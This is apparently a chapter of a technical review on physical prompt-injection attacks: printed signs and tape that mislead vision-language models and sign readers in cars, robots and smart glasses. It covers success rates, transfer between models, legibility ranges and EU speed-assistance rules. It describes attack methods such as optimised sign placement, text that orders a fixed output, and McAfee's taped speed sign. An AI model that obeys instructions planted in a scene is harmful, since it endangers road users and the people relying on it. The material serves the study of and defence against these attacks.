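### When does an answer count as a success?

PPIA counts an attack as successful whenever the answer contains the target word. If the target is "stop" and the model replies, "A sign tells me to stop, but the path is clear, so I will continue," the reply counts as a success even though the model resisted the attack. If the target is "no", a truthful answer such as "there are no traffic lights" could also count.

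This is less of a problem on the vehicle because the model has to output a command. But "stop" is one of the permitted commands, and a conservative model might choose it even with no sign present. The paper gives no rate for the same routes with the text removed, so it's unclear how much of the 80 to 98 per cent is due to the sign rather than the model's ordinary behaviour.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, used a stricter test. They put signs in virtual and real places and asked models to describe the scene. A separate model sorted the answers into four groups: those that obeyed the sign, shifted towards its false claim, only mentioned its text, or showed no effect. Only the first two counted as successes. Without a sign, few models would call a suburban street a library, so the baseline should also be close to zero.

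Their method searches over six numbers that set the sign's position and orientation. An AI planner proposes four placements at a time and scores each by whether the attack works, minus a penalty for looking physically implausible. If a placement closely resembles an earlier one, the planner estimates its score from past trials. In virtual scenes, this method misled Gemini 2.5 Flash in 58 to 62 per cent of cases, compared with 29 to 33 per cent when the planner made a single suggestion. Placement mattered much more here than in PPIA's physical test of three locations.

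Artificial motion blur reduced the success rate from about 65 to 56 per cent for two other models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With real signs, their rates were 56 and 52 per cent. The test with real signs used 216 pictures, but these included blurred, cropped, rotated or recoloured copies, so there were far fewer separate scenes.

### Newer models through smart glasses

The smart-glasses experiment by Li and colleagues also varied distance and included models released after those in PPIA. In its navigation task, for example, an attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the sign. The rates below combine six kinds of attack.

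| Model | 1 metre | 2 metres | 2.5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7% | 50.0% | 28.6% |

At 2 metres, GPT-4o followed the text 91 per cent of the time in PPIA's vehicle test but only 4.8 per cent here. Stricter scoring here may explain part of the gap. The cameras, prints and tasks also differed, and PPIA's signs used the system's name. A success rate at 2 metres is therefore hard to interpret without details of the rest of the set-up.

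Newer models are not consistently safer. When the distance to the text increased from 1 to 2.5 metres, the attack's success rate fell to zero on GPT-4o but stayed at almost three quarters of its original level on Gemini 3 Flash. This is plausibly because Gemini reads small text better, which would let a sign mislead it from further away. Viewing the text from 45 degrees reduced the success rate on Gemini 3 Flash only from 36.6 to 28.6 per cent, and dim light hardly changed it.

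Li and colleagues also tried fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. People are less likely to notice such a sign, but the attacker has to control the lighting as well as the text.

### A car approaching a sign

PPIA's results seem to suggest that a car would pass a sign too quickly for the attack to matter. Take a camera with a 60-degree horizontal view and a picture in the usual 16:9 shape. At distance *d*, the picture covers an area 2*d* tan 30° wide and 9/16 as high, or about 0.75*d*² in total. A sign of 0.9 by 0.6 metres has an area of 0.54 square metres, so it fills

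0.54 / (0.75 d²) = 0.72 / d²

of the picture. To fill 5 per cent, where GPT-4o followed the text in most of the city tests, the sign has to be within about 3.8 metres. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 0.27 seconds. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which needed the text to fill about 13 per cent, the sign has to be within 2.4 metres, which leaves 0.17 seconds.

Even this assumes that the sign is straight ahead, perhaps on the back of another vehicle. If its centre is 3 metres to one side of the camera, its outer edge leaves the picture when the car is still 6 metres away. At that distance, the sign fills only 2 per cent of the picture. A side camera could pick it up later, but only almost edge-on, because the sign faces oncoming traffic.

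However, the share of the picture is a poor measure of legibility. Doubling the camera's resolution leaves the share unchanged but gives each letter twice as many pixels in height. Suppose the sign has capitals 10 centimetres tall and the model needs 8 pixels per letter, close to the limit in the tests with clean type. The distance at which it can read the sign then depends on the width of the picture that reaches the model:

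| Picture width | Readable from | Time to reach the sign at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 336 pixels | 3.6 metres | 0.3 seconds |
| 1,024 pixels | 11 metres | 0.8 seconds |
| 1,920 pixels | 21 metres | 1.5 seconds |
| 3,840 pixels | 42 metres | 3.0 seconds |

These ranges are best cases for the attacker because they ignore blur and glare. A sign this size also has room for only about 35 such capitals, and a longer message needs smaller letters. For the same sign and angle of view, the range in the last row is more than ten times the range in the first. A good camera doesn't help the attacker if the software shrinks its pictures to 336 pixels before the model receives them.

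Cropping can restore some of the lost range. Suppose the software cuts a strip 480 pixels wide, containing the sign, from a picture 1,920 pixels wide. If it shrinks the strip to 336 pixels wide, the letters keep 70 per cent of their original height, compared with 17.5 per cent if it shrinks the whole picture to that width. The model can then read the sign from about 15 metres away. A crop that excludes the sign stops the attack.

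Speed matters because a vision-language model may take a second or more to process a picture. If it processes one picture per second, a car could pass a sign that is readable for 0.3 seconds without the model receiving a legible view. A delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second takes nearly 4 seconds to cover the last 3.8 metres. A car waiting behind a van could have the same sign in view for half a minute, with no motion blur and time for many pictures. If the sign is illegible in the first picture, though, near-identical ones add little.

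## Why an attack works on one model or system and fails on another

A sign may be legible to the camera and still fail to mislead a system, because success also depends on the question, the model and the rest of the system. These factors may partly explain why GPT-4o's results on the PPIA vehicle and through smart glasses differed so much.

Researchers say an attack transfers when it succeeds on something other than the target its designer worked with. They use the word for five changes: to new images, to new questions, to new models, to new pipelines, and from an image file to a physical object. An attack can still work after one of these changes and fail under another.

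### Five meanings of transfer

A sign transfers to new images if it works in pictures its designer never used. CHAI's signs did so when the search had covered many pictures, but much less often when it had covered only one. A model's weakness can also persist from one collection of photographs to another. Westerhoff and colleagues tested their models on SCAM and on two older collections of real photographs with misleading words, RTA-100 and the much smaller PAINT. OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 encoder named the object correctly in 34 per cent of the photographs in SCAM, 34 per cent in PAINT and 40 per cent in RTA-100. GPT-4o scored between 97 and 99 per cent on all three. A model's score on one collection therefore predicts its score on another fairly well, as long as the attack is still a single misleading word.

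An attack transfers to new questions if the sign still works when the user asks something the attacker did not plan for. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* compares PPIA with three earlier methods, including SceneTAP, and finds that the earlier methods all did much worse when the question changed, while PPIA did best. This is not very surprising, because the word "taxi" is a plausible answer only if someone asks what an object is, whereas an order to output a fixed word is equally relevant to every question.

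Small details of an image can greatly affect whether an attack works on new models. In its digital tests, *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) used images containing a written instruction to call a software tool. With the text at the top of the image, the attack worked in 47 per cent of trials on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and in 85 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the text in other positions, it worked in 36 to 63 per cent of trials on Gemini, but in no more than 18 per cent on Claude and 14 per cent on GPT-5.5. Whether the attack appears to work on all three models or mainly on Gemini therefore depends on which positions are tested.

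The same model can also receive different inputs in different pipelines: the whole photograph in one, a cropped strip in another, and only the text extracted by OCR software in a third. Resistance doesn't reliably carry over between systems either. LLaVA did not become more resistant to sticky notes when it was given an encoder that resisted them better on its own.

Moving from a file to a physical object adds distance, light and viewing angle. Li and colleagues report success rates of up to 96 per cent with edited pictures and up to 60 per cent with printed signs seen through smart glasses. (The second figure is presumably an average over tasks, since the printed signs worked every time on one model in three of the six tasks.) The models ranked roughly the same in both settings, with Qwen and Gemini models the easiest to mislead. But when the team screened its wording digitally, it put the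 text underneath the scene, where it could not appear slanted or dim as a printed sign can.

An attack's success under one of these changes is weak evidence that it will work under the others. For example, PPIA's orders carry over well to new questions, but on the vehicle they lost most of their effect at steep viewing angles.

### Why readable text might transfer more easily

An attacker who computes a pattern usually works with a model whose weights are available. The model's gradient gives the direction in which to change the pixels so that its error grows fastest. Let g_A be the gradient of this available model, A, and g_B the gradient of the victim's model, B. If the attacker makes a small change of total size η in the direction of g_A, then approximately:

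increase in A's error = η ‖g_A‖

increase in B's error = η ‖g_B‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. If both models respond to the same pixel changes, cos θ is close to 1 and the pattern transfers. If their gradients are unrelated, cos θ is close to zero and the pattern has almost no effect on B. An image 336 pixels square has 338,688 colour values, and two random directions among that many values typically have a cosine of about 0.002. The gradients of real models are more alike than that because the models learn from similar photographs, but a pattern can easily depend on peculiarities of A that B doesn't share.

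Attacks that use readable text can work across models even when the models' gradients don't match. Models with very different weights can all learn what "bridge closed" means, because they learn it from the same language.

Balakrishnan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that text hard for one model to read tends to be hard for others. They used two embedding models, which turn text and images into comparable vectors as CLIP does, to measure the distance between a written request and a picture of the same request. The smaller the distance, the more often the picture worked as an attack. This held for all four vision-language models they tested, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. Heavy distortion of the text increased the distance by 10 to 12 per cent and cut the attack's success by 34 to 96 per cent. These results concern legibility, so we can't infer from them whether persuasive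 wording transfers equally well.

*Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of text and computed patterns. The researchers gave LLaVA 1,000 questions about real traffic scenes from the LingoQA dataset, along with the correct answers, and had it write a false answer to each. They then added the false answers to the pictures digitally and tested four models. They did the same with questions about simulated scenes, such as how many cars were present. The table gives the share of each model's answers that no longer agreed with its original answer, according to an automatic judge.

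| Model | LingoQA questions | Counting questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 66.7% | 80.5% |
| Imp | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| VILA | 45.9% | 82.5% |
| LLaVA | 59.8% | 65.5% |

LLaVA wrote the false answers, but it was not the easiest model to mislead on either set, and on counting it was the hardest. This is what one would expect if the text works through its meaning and not through some peculiarity of the model that wrote it. (A changed answer isn't always the attacker's answer, so these figures are not strictly attack success rates.)

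For comparison, Chung and colleagues computed faint patterns on CLIP and on ALBEF, an older image-text model. Each pattern covered the whole picture and changed each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Answers stayed exactly the same in 37 per cent of cases with the CLIP pattern, 35 per cent with the ALBEF pattern and 7 per cent with the text.

The text attack changed more answers than the patterns did, but the patterns seem to have changed answers more thoroughly. Two other measures in the same comparison score how closely the new answer resembles the old one in wording and meaning. Resemblance was higher under the text attack, probably because "15 cars" is very similar to "10 cars" even though the number is wrong.

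The comparison also gave the text a large advantage. Its four scores are identical to those Chung and colleagues list elsewhere for Qwen-VL on counting, where the attack combined false answers to several known questions. The patterns came from other models, and nothing suggests that the team fitted them to the questions. Knowing the questions could therefore explain part of the result. The models are also very old now.

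The effect of the wording also depended on the type of question. Chung and colleagues added command words and conjunctions to text that combined several false answers. This made the attack stronger on all four models when the question was about a particular object, but weaker on all four when it was about the number of objects.

### Patches as a comparison case

If computed patterns mostly exploit one model's peculiarities, a patch made for one driving model should usually fail on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the CARLA simulator. The patches contain no message a person could read, so they are a comparison case rather than scene-text attacks.

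The three targets were the open research models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one scene, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 kilometres an hour, and the patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend driving on. In the other, the car was on a highway at 85 kilometres an hour, and the patch on a billboard was meant to make the model recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

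The team searched for patches without using the models' gradients. In each round, the search tested the current patch with each of 20 random patterns added and then subtracted, and used the 40 results to estimate the best direction for the next change. The 150 rounds took about 6,000 queries per patch. The search also varied the patch's position, brightness and contrast slightly, which should discourage patterns that work only with exact pixel values.

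Each cell below gives the attack success rate at the crossing, followed by the rate on the highway.

| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% / 78.3% | 58.3% / 61.7% | 62.1% / 65.4% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% / 64.2% | 84.4% / 85.7% | 68.5% / 70.8% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% / 68.1% | 72.1% / 74.3% | 71.7% / 73.9% |

Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate from model *i* to model *j* as

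transfer rate = ASRᵢⱼ / ASRᵢᵢ

where ASRᵢⱼ is the success rate on model *j* of the patch made for model *i*. At the crossing, the Dolphins patch has a transfer rate to OmniDrive of 58.3 / 76.0, or 0.77. The average that they report over all six transfers is 0.815 at the crossing and 0.833 on the highway.

One entry in each scene doesn't follow the formula. At the crossing, the LeapVAD patch succeeded 72.1 per cent of the time on OmniDrive and 71.7 per cent on LeapVAD itself, so its transfer rate should be 1.01. The paper gives 0.85, the result of dividing by OmniDrive's own rate of 84.4 per cent instead. The highway results contain the same error. Correcting both raises the averages only to 0.84 and 0.85, but it changes the ranking. OmniDrive then has the highest average incoming transfer rate in both scenes, at about 0.89 and 0.90, which is at odds with Fernandez and colleagues' conclusion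 that its different encoder partly isolates it from patches made for other models.

These patches transferred well, which is evidence against the idea that a computed pattern works only on the model it was computed for. But the three models may be too similar to test that idea properly. Dolphins uses a CLIP encoder, the paper also groups LeapVAD's encoder with CLIP, and OmniDrive uses a related encoder called EVA-CLIP. Similarly, the optimised watermarks for document readers transferred well between closely related models but poorly between families.

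The test was also small, with five simulated drives for each combination of patch, model and scene. The results tables don't include how often the models made unsafe recommendations without a patch. The experiment also didn't test an ordinary advertisement in the same place, so a bright panel beside the road might distract all three models whatever its pattern. A test of whether text transfers better would need to put a readable sign and a patch of the same size in the same place, and show both to models that the attacker had never queried.

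### Better reading and better judgement

For an instruction attack, we can split the chance of success into two parts:

P(success) = P(reads the text) × P(follows it, having read it)

A better model is usually more likely to read the text in an attack, because it can read smaller or fainter writing. Once it has read the text, it could be either more or less likely to follow it. It might be better at recognising that a stranger's sign has no authority, or it might be better at following instructions, including those on the sign. For example, if a model reads half of all signs and follows 80 per cent of those it reads, the attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If a better model reads 95 per cent of signs and follows 30 per cent of those, success falls to about 29 per cent. If it follows 60 per cent of those it reads, success rises to 57 per cent.

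*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) measures separately whether models can read commands hidden in images of documents and whether they obey them. One reading test required the model to copy out the command without obeying it, and the other required it to identify what the command asked for. Gemini passed both tests for more than 90 per cent of the commands to add something to an answer or change its format, but it carried out far fewer. GPT-5-nano passed both for more than half and carried out none. Among the commands it had copied correctly, a Qwen model obeyed none of the "add" commands and 3.7 per cent of the "format" commands. For these models and commands, difficulty reading was not the main reason the attacks failed.

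Copying is an imperfect test of reading, though. With another type of command, the model carried out the command instead of copying it in 89 of 90 replies. The test counts those replies as failures, even though the model must have read the command to obey it.

Legibility matters more in some models than in others. In *Repeat-After-Me*, shrinking the text to 8 pixels cut the attack's success rate from 47 to 7 per cent on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 47 to 5 per cent on GPT-5.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 65 per cent or above at every size. Lowering the contrast cut the rate to zero on Claude and GPT-5.5 but barely affected Gemini. Perhaps Claude and GPT-5.5 give less weight to text that looks incidental, whether because it is small, faint or out of the way. The results for position suggest that reading ability isn't the whole explanation, because moving the text away from the top of the image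 made the attack much weaker without making the text illegible.

Larger models aren't consistently safer or more vulnerable. Li and colleagues included two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL in the smart-glasses tests. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the false directions on the sign in 4 per cent of trials, and the 72-billion-parameter model did so in 77 per cent. For signs that denied a hazard, the rates were 19 and 100 per cent. The two models had identical rates on three other tasks, which involved insults or slanted descriptions. In PPIA's results for Llama 3.2, the 90-billion version was easier to mislead than the 11-billion version on all three outdoor tasks, but slightly harder to mislead on two of the three indoor tasks.

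LLaVA showed the opposite pattern on SCAM, where its largest version was much harder to fool than the smaller ones. The largest version scored only modestly higher than the 13-billion-parameter version on OCRBench, a reading test (574 compared with 537), so better reading alone probably doesn't explain why it was harder to fool.

The type of attack may explain these differences. A sticky note in SCAM shows a wrong answer, which the model can reject by comparing the note with the object. The smart-glasses tests used printed orders, so a stronger tendency to follow instructions could help the attacker. This fits the results for Qwen and LLaVA, but these models differ in many other ways, and neither study tested this explanation.

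A model can also seem secure because it reads poorly. The PPIA paper suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted the attack signs because it was worse at interpreting text in images. If so, a successor that reads better could lose this protection. Asking the model to copy out each sign would have helped to settle the question.

### Why GPT-4o looks safe in one test and unsafe in another

Sticky notes reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on SCAM only from 99.5 to 96.8 per cent. PPIA's orders succeeded on the same model in 88 to 98 per cent of simulated trials, depending on the task and setting, and in 95 per cent of trials on the vehicle.

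These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. SCAM tests whether a stray word can outweigh an object in plain view when the model has only two answers to choose from. PPIA tests whether the model obeys an order when it can answer in its own words. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in only 0.5 per cent of SCAM's photographs when the word was covered, so the word raised the error rate by about 2.7 percentage points. PPIA has no similar baseline, so nobody can calculate how much its signs added.

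Even the ranking of two models can change between tests. The next table compares GPT-4o with its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. It shows the share of wrong answers for SCAM and the attack success rate for the other tests.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| SCAM, handwritten word | 3% | 15% |
| PPIA, questions about a city | 92% | 20% |
| PPIA, navigation in a city | 98% | 95% |
| Smart glasses, false directions | 0% | 27% |
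| Smart glasses, denial of a hazard | 62% | 8% |

Whether GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini is safer depends on the attack. GPT-4o was safer against sticky notes and false directions, while GPT-4o mini was safer against text denying a hazard and against PPIA's instructions in question answering. The smart-glasses figures are imprecise because they come from few trials, but the gaps between the models are too large to be due to chance.

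### What happens between the picture and the action

The parts of a system outside the model can weaken or strengthen an attack. One important choice is whether the model receives the picture itself or text that OCR software has extracted from it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues gave four models the same harmful requests as typed text and as images. GPT-4o complied with 36 per cent of the typed requests but only 8 per cent of those in images; for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 47 and 22 per cent. Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-VL-4B complied at similar rates with both formats. A system that reads a sign with OCR and passes the words to GPT-4o as typed text may therefore make an instruction attack more effective, although the requests in this experiment came from the user, and models might respond differently to instructions on a sign. Text from OCR also arrives without the rest of the scene, so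 the model can't see that the words were on a sticky note. But plain OCR may miss a sign that a vision-language model would have read.

To see how the stages combine, suppose a delivery robot passes a board that falsely says the path ahead is closed. The numbers in this example are invented.

A detector first searches the picture for people, vehicles and signs, and passes on the parts that contain them. It detects the board in 80 per cent of approaches, and the words are still legible after cropping and resizing in 90 per cent of those. A vision-language model then reads each crop and reports a closed path in 60 per cent of frames.

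Next comes fusion, where the system combines evidence from different moments or sensors. This robot accepts a closure only if at least four of five frames agree. If the frames are independent, the chance of that is

5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.337

or about 34 per cent. If all five frames always succeed or fail together, the vote makes no difference and the chance is 60 per cent.

In the last stage, the planner decides what to do about the closure. It takes the detour in 90 per cent of cases and otherwise asks an operator. For independent frames, the overall chance of a successful attack is

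0.8 × 0.9 × 0.337 × 0.9 = 0.22

or 22 per cent. If the frames fail together, it is 39 per cent. A laboratory that showed the model clear pictures of the board would have reported 60 per cent. Each number in the product has to be the rate among cases that passed the previous stage. One can't take five success rates from five separate studies and multiply them.

Real frames usually fall between the two extremes. A robot standing still is close to the second, because its frames are nearly identical, while frames from a moving vehicle differ more. In the CARLA experiment, the team sampled frames half a second apart, and a car at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 4 metres in that time. Even so, patches made for one model misled the others in 65 to 79 per cent of frames at the crossing. We can't tell from these averages whether the failures occurred in long runs or were scattered, which a designer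 would need to know.

The vote's effect also depends on how strong the attack is. The figures below again assume that frames are independent.

| Success per frame | Success when four of five must agree |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 90% | 92% |

When the success rate per frame is above about 87 per cent, the vote makes the attack slightly more likely to succeed, because it discards the few frames the model read correctly. Repeated votes also help the attacker. If the success rate is 60 per cent per frame, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one of two separate five-frame groups accepts the false closure. A single mistake can be enough if the system stores the result, as some commercial cars store the signs they have passed.

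A system could also put the same frame to several models and take a majority vote. This fails if an attack transfers well between them. The patch made for LeapVAD misled the three driving models at the crossing in 65, 72 and 72 per cent of cases. If those failures were independent, the majority would be wrong 78 per cent of the time, more often than any one model alone. Fernandez and colleagues report that combining the models' predictions reduced the attacks' success, but only to between 58 and 64 per cent.

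## Driver assistance and automated driving

Vehicles differ greatly in the stages between the camera and the controls, and so in the harm a misleading sign could do. Many cars on sale have traffic-sign recognition, which uses a camera behind the windscreen to look for signs from a fixed catalogue, such as speed limits and stop signs. The driver sees the result on the instrument panel, the central screen or a head-up display, as Menon explains in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* (2026). Such a system can't act on a written order, because the catalogue contains none, but it can misread a number or accept a counterfeit sign.

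Automated vehicles, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, combine cameras with radar, detailed maps and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In a third kind of system, a vision-language model proposes the driving actions. *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, 2025) distinguishes these vision-language-action models, or VLAs, from "passive" models that describe a scene but don't decide how to act. Of the three kinds of system, VLAs are the one in which a printed command can affect the controls most directly.

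### Language models on the road in 2026

Waymo uses a vision-language model in a supporting role. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained using Google's Gemini that works beside a faster network that processes sensor data. Both send their output to a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's path. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road that still has a clear lane. The sensors would detect room to pass, but the language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

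*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the language model passing on text and reasons as well as vectors. The full models are too large for a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them and gives the on-board system a similar structure. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the language model's contributions "hints" and describes such models as too slow for real-time control.

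Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, gives its model a larger role. It released its VLA Driver Model in August 2025 and fully deployed it to users of its AD Max assistance system in September, according to 42HOW's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025). The model is standard on the i8 and i6, according to a Li Auto stock-exchange filing. An update in January 2026 refined its control of steering and speed in traffic jams and at difficult turns, according to Gasgoo's *Li Auto OTA 8.2 Update Released, Enhanced VLA Driver Model Launches*. Li Auto sells this as driver assistance, so a person remains behind the wheel.

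Tesla is harder to classify. Release notes for its supervised self-driving software, collected in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.7*, include a plan to extend "reasoning" from destination handling to all behaviours. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, had earlier said reasoning was active in rerouting around construction and in parking choices, according to Teslarati. Neither statement identifies the reasoning component as a language model. A June update, described in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), expanded the software's understanding of traffic signs.

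*Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) cites a source at a self-driving company who said that no production car is yet controlled solely by a vision-language model. Li Auto's cars use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, so the claim now depends heavily on the word "solely". It may still hold, because other software may check what the VLA proposes.

### Tape on a speed-limit sign

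Most of the evidence on production cars comes from simpler sign readers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs could consistently fool a commercial reader in real driving conditions. In February 2020, the security company McAfee published a better-known demonstration, the result of 18 months' work.

McAfee's researchers first computed sticker patterns that made their own webcam-based classifier misread signs. Similar stickers on a 35 mph sign caused the cameras in a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X to read it as 85. The team then used fewer stickers until only a strip of black tape about two inches long remained, extending the middle stroke of the 3. The cameras still read 85, so the computed pattern was unnecessary. Many people who saw the taped sign didn't notice the change.

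Both cars used a Mobileye camera system with an EyeQ3 chip. The false limit appeared on the driver's display and could also affect the car's speed, because a cruise-control function adopted the limit as its target. When the driver double-tapped the control lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The testers braked well before it reached that speed, so MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* overstates the result when it reports that both cars sped up by 50 mph. A limit of 85 mph is extremely rare in the United States, and comparing the reading with a map or even with the type of road would probably have exposed the error.

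McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019. Neither announced plans to fix the existing cameras, though Mobileye said that newer versions dealt with the problem. McAfee tried a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera and could not fool it, but described that test as very limited. Tesla's newest cars at the time no longer used Mobileye's technology and did not appear to read traffic signs. Steve Povolny, a McAfee researcher, told Fortune (2020) that he thought real attacks of this sort were unlikely until cars became truly autonomous.

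### Hiding signs from newer cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from a different popular brand. They tried to keep the cars from detecting signs by using adversarial patches, which are computed stickers. Success rates for these patches don't carry over to readable text, but the experiment also showed how the cars process any sign they detect.

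The team reproduced three published methods and computed each pattern on two openly available detectors. They put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and tested each car on the kinds of sign it could recognise. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car did not show the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer between research models. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars.

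Part of the gap may come from the low test speed. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, so each approach lasted around 22 seconds. At 35 mph it would last about 3 seconds, and the cars would have far fewer chances to detect the real sign. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. To get that figure, they counted the total sales of five brands, including one they did not test, and assumed that one model can represent its whole brand.

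### Cars that remember a sign's location

To investigate why the stickers had failed so often, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a normal sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, in every run. They had stored its type and location, and they cleared the record only after passing that spot. (They also showed a new speed limit only once the car was about halfway past the sign, which is where the limit begins to apply.)

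This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to fake one. If the car detects a real sign even briefly, it will remember it, so a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach. A fake sign needs to fool the car only once. Suppose the approach consists of *m* stretches of road, each long enough for the car to register a sign, and the attack works in stretch *j* with probability fⱼ. If the stretches are independent:

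hiding succeeds = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

faking succeeds = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With five stretches and the same probability in each, the results are as follows.

| Success in each stretch | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | more than 99.9% |

The difference is largest at 50 per cent, where it reaches nearly 94 points. As with votes over several frames, it would be smaller in practice, because the stretches are not fully independent.

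Wang and colleagues also photographed printed attacks outdoors and applied these formulas to the results from six research detectors. For one of the three methods, they estimated success rates of 12.4 per cent for hiding a stop sign and 64.2 per cent for faking one. When the calculation left out memory, hiding seemed easier than faking. The team did not test fake signs on the four cars, so the 64.2 per cent figure remains an estimate.

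The cars' memory of signs probably doesn't fully explain why the stickers failed. One of the four cars kept no sign in memory for more than 20 seconds, yet none of the stickers worked on it either. Its detector may have differed too much from the ones the team used to compute the stickers.

An altered number, such as McAfee's 35, is a different problem because the car may read the sign correctly at one distance and incorrectly at another. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the car uses the reading taken closest to the speed-limit sign. Otherwise it uses the first reading, so the attack has to work from far away, where the text looks small.

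### From a wrong number to the brakes

The EU's rules on intelligent speed assistance set out what a car may do with a speed limit it has read. All new vehicle types have needed the system since July 2022, and all new vehicles since July 2024, according to the Council of the European Union (2021). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021) contains the technical requirements.

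When the car exceeds the current speed limit, the system must show the driver the limit and either warn the driver or control the speed. The warning can be a flashing symbol followed by a sound, or a push or vibration from the accelerator pedal. The sound begins after 3 seconds if the car is at least 30 per cent over the limit and after 6 seconds if it is slightly over. It stops within 5 seconds.

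Speed control reduces engine power and, in cars and vans, may also apply the brakes. It must not slow the vehicle at more than 3 metres per second squared, which is much gentler than an emergency stop. If a car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway reads a false limit of 30 km/h, slowing to that speed at the maximum permitted rate takes 7.4 seconds and about 144 metres. The driver can stop this by pressing the accelerator harder, and can also switch the whole system off until the car next starts.

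The effect of a misread sign depends on whether the false limit is too low or too high:

| Function | False limit too low | False limit too high |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows the wrong limit | Shows the wrong limit |
| Warning | Warns a driver who is within the real limit | Stays silent when the driver exceeds the real limit |
| Speed control | Slows the car unnecessarily | Allows the car to exceed the real limit |
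| Cruise control that adopts the reading | Slows the car | Can speed the car up |

The first three rows describe functions in the EU rules, none of which can make a car accelerate. The acceleration in McAfee's test required the function in the last row. A false low limit is therefore a more direct way to affect a car through speed assistance than a false high one, and the danger comes mainly from traffic behind the car.

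The rules allow a fair number of ordinary errors. On a test drive of up to 400 kilometres, the system must show the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance overall and 80 per cent of the distance on each type of road. On a 400-kilometre drive, a car could show the wrong limit for 40 kilometres and still pass. The test conditions also exclude signs with significant damage, including vandalism, so a system can be approved without being tested on a sign with tape on it.

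The regulation lets manufacturers determine the speed limit from signs, roadside signals, map data or a combination. One of the approval tests seems to limit the use of maps as a defence against false signs, because inspectors put up at least three speed-limit signs whose positions are missing from the car's map. On a public road, these signs must differ from the usual ones. The car has to show each new limit within 2 seconds of passing the sign, after a clear view that may last only 1 second.

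The test is meant to ensure that cars recognise temporary speed limits at roadworks. But a car cannot distinguish an inspector's unexpected sign from a prankster's. A car that rejected every sign missing from its map would fail the test, unless it received information about the sign from another source, such as other vehicles. Maps also go out of date. Manufacturers must provide free updates at least once a year for seven years, and may charge for them afterwards.

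Outside the EU, cars might not compare the two sources. Wang and colleagues looked at the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign recognition in the United States, and for 12 of them found only the camera mentioned as a source. This is fairly weak evidence, since a manual doesn't have to describe everything the software does.

### Would the rest of the car catch a false sign?

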